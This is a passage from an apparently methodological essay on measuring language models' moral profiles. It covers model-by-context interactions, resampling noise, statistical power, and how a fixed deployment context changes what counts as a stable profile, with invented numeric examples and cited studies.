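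| No pattern repeats | Compare two large, separate sets of answers from the same contexts | The study found no profile of this kind | Only what models have in common |

A study will often find more than one of these patterns. A model could have a response bias of half a point and also rate authority lower in legal advice than in news articles. The researcher should deal with keying first, because a bias that is stronger in one format than in another could otherwise be mistaken for an if-then pattern.

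The persona result supports a stable profile only if the model's default character is stable across several tasks. A default that returns when the persona is removed from the prompt may be stable only under that bare prompt. Even if the default is stable across tasks, the conclusion applies only to the default character.

#### Finding a repeatable if-then pattern

A researcher can look for an if-then pattern by collecting two separate sets of answers from the same models in the same contexts. In each set, she subtracts each model's average and each context's average. The remainders contain the interaction between model and context, plus noise. If the interaction is real, the remainders in the first set will correlate with those in the second.

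With the invented variances from before, the expected correlation is $0.06/(0.06+0.10)$, or 0.38, if each set has one answer per model and context. With ten answers it rises to $0.06/(0.06+0.01)$, or 0.86, even though the models' dispositions are the same. A researcher with one answer per context could easily mistake a strong if-then pattern for a weak one, or miss it in a small study.

If she collects only one set with a single answer per context, she cannot separate the interaction from resampling noise. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, a 2026 study of clinical ratings, acknowledges this limit in its own design. *Measure what Matters* (2025) has a related problem. Models took on different personas and answered questions about how to act in various situations. The situation explained about 39% of the variance in the answers and the persona about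 4%. The paper warns against treating the remaining 57% as pure noise, because it may include ways in which particular personas respond to particular situations.

Repeating the questions can show how much of the unexplained variance is noise. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), GPT-5-mini answered survey questions in the role of people described to it. The descriptions left a variance of 0.147 unexplained, on a scale where 1 is the variance among real people. When the researchers repeated the same questions with the same descriptions, the answers had a variance of 0.098. Noise could therefore account for about two-thirds of the unexplained variance. The two figures come from different samples, so the remaining third is only a rough estimate of what might be systematic.

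A useful if-then pattern has to hold for new prompts, so repeating the same ones is still not enough. The researcher should also write several new prompts for each type of task and check whether the pattern holds.

#### When nothing repeats

A failure to find any pattern is informative only if the study could have found one. Before concluding that a model has no moral profile, a researcher should work out how large an interaction or model component would have to be for her design to detect it. A study of five models, with one answer from each model in each of three contexts, could miss even a large effect. The conclusion also applies only to the attribute she tested. A model might have no general level of deference to authority but still have a consistent attitude to lying to a user.

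Chetvergov and colleagues count model set-ups without enough usable data as unmeasured, not as inconsistent. In Hung's study, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18% of the questions and answered zero to every exchange-rate question that he could score, so he had to leave it out. If he had treated those zeros as indifference, Claude would have appeared to have a very stable profile, but the zeros showed only how it responds to that kind of question.

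### What the prediction is about

Every split of this kind depends on which conditions the researcher wants to generalize over. Messing treats the wording of a prompt as one draw from many possible wordings, because an evaluation's result should not depend on it. He treats the temperature and the judge as fixed, because evaluators choose them on purpose. An operator can also treat a system prompt as fixed. A bank that has already written the prompt for its customer service bot doesn't need a score that holds under other prompts.

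Fixing the context changes what counts as error. In the invented example, the interaction variance of 0.06 made it harder to estimate a model's general level, but an operator who will use the models in only one context wants to measure that variance too. The models' true differences now have a variance of 0.10 instead of 0.04, and ten answers from each model measure them with a reliability of 0.91. Even if the general component were zero, the models would still differ measurably in that context. A deployed system can therefore have a stable, measurable moral profile even when its underlying model has none that carries over from one job to another.

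Predictions then apply to the deployed product in a fixed configuration. Chetvergov and colleagues fix the weights, the sampling settings, the tokenizer, the prompt format and the software that runs the model. Even in one configuration, a product handles many kinds of situations. A system that sorts complaints against the police will receive some about parking fines and others about broken bones, and the operator should test it on both before relying on an average.

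Sharing a base model may do little to give two systems the same profile. Hung compared Llama 3.1 70B with Hermes 3, which another company trained from the same base weights, and found that their preference rankings correlated at only 0.05. This is weak evidence, because Hermes gave usable answers to 37% of the questions and its ranking did not closely match any other model's.

Defining a profile for the bare weights is also difficult, because an average over contexts depends on the mix of contexts. Suppose model A scores 4 on authority in news articles and 2 in legal advice, while model B scores 3 in both. If 80% of the work is news, A averages 3.6 and is more deferential than B. If 80% is legal advice, A averages 2.4 and is less deferential. If A scored higher than B in both tasks, the mix would not matter, and a buyer could rank the weights themselves. Here the ranking depends on the mix,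 which the weights don't determine, so the buyer can't tell which model is more deferential without first specifying the work.
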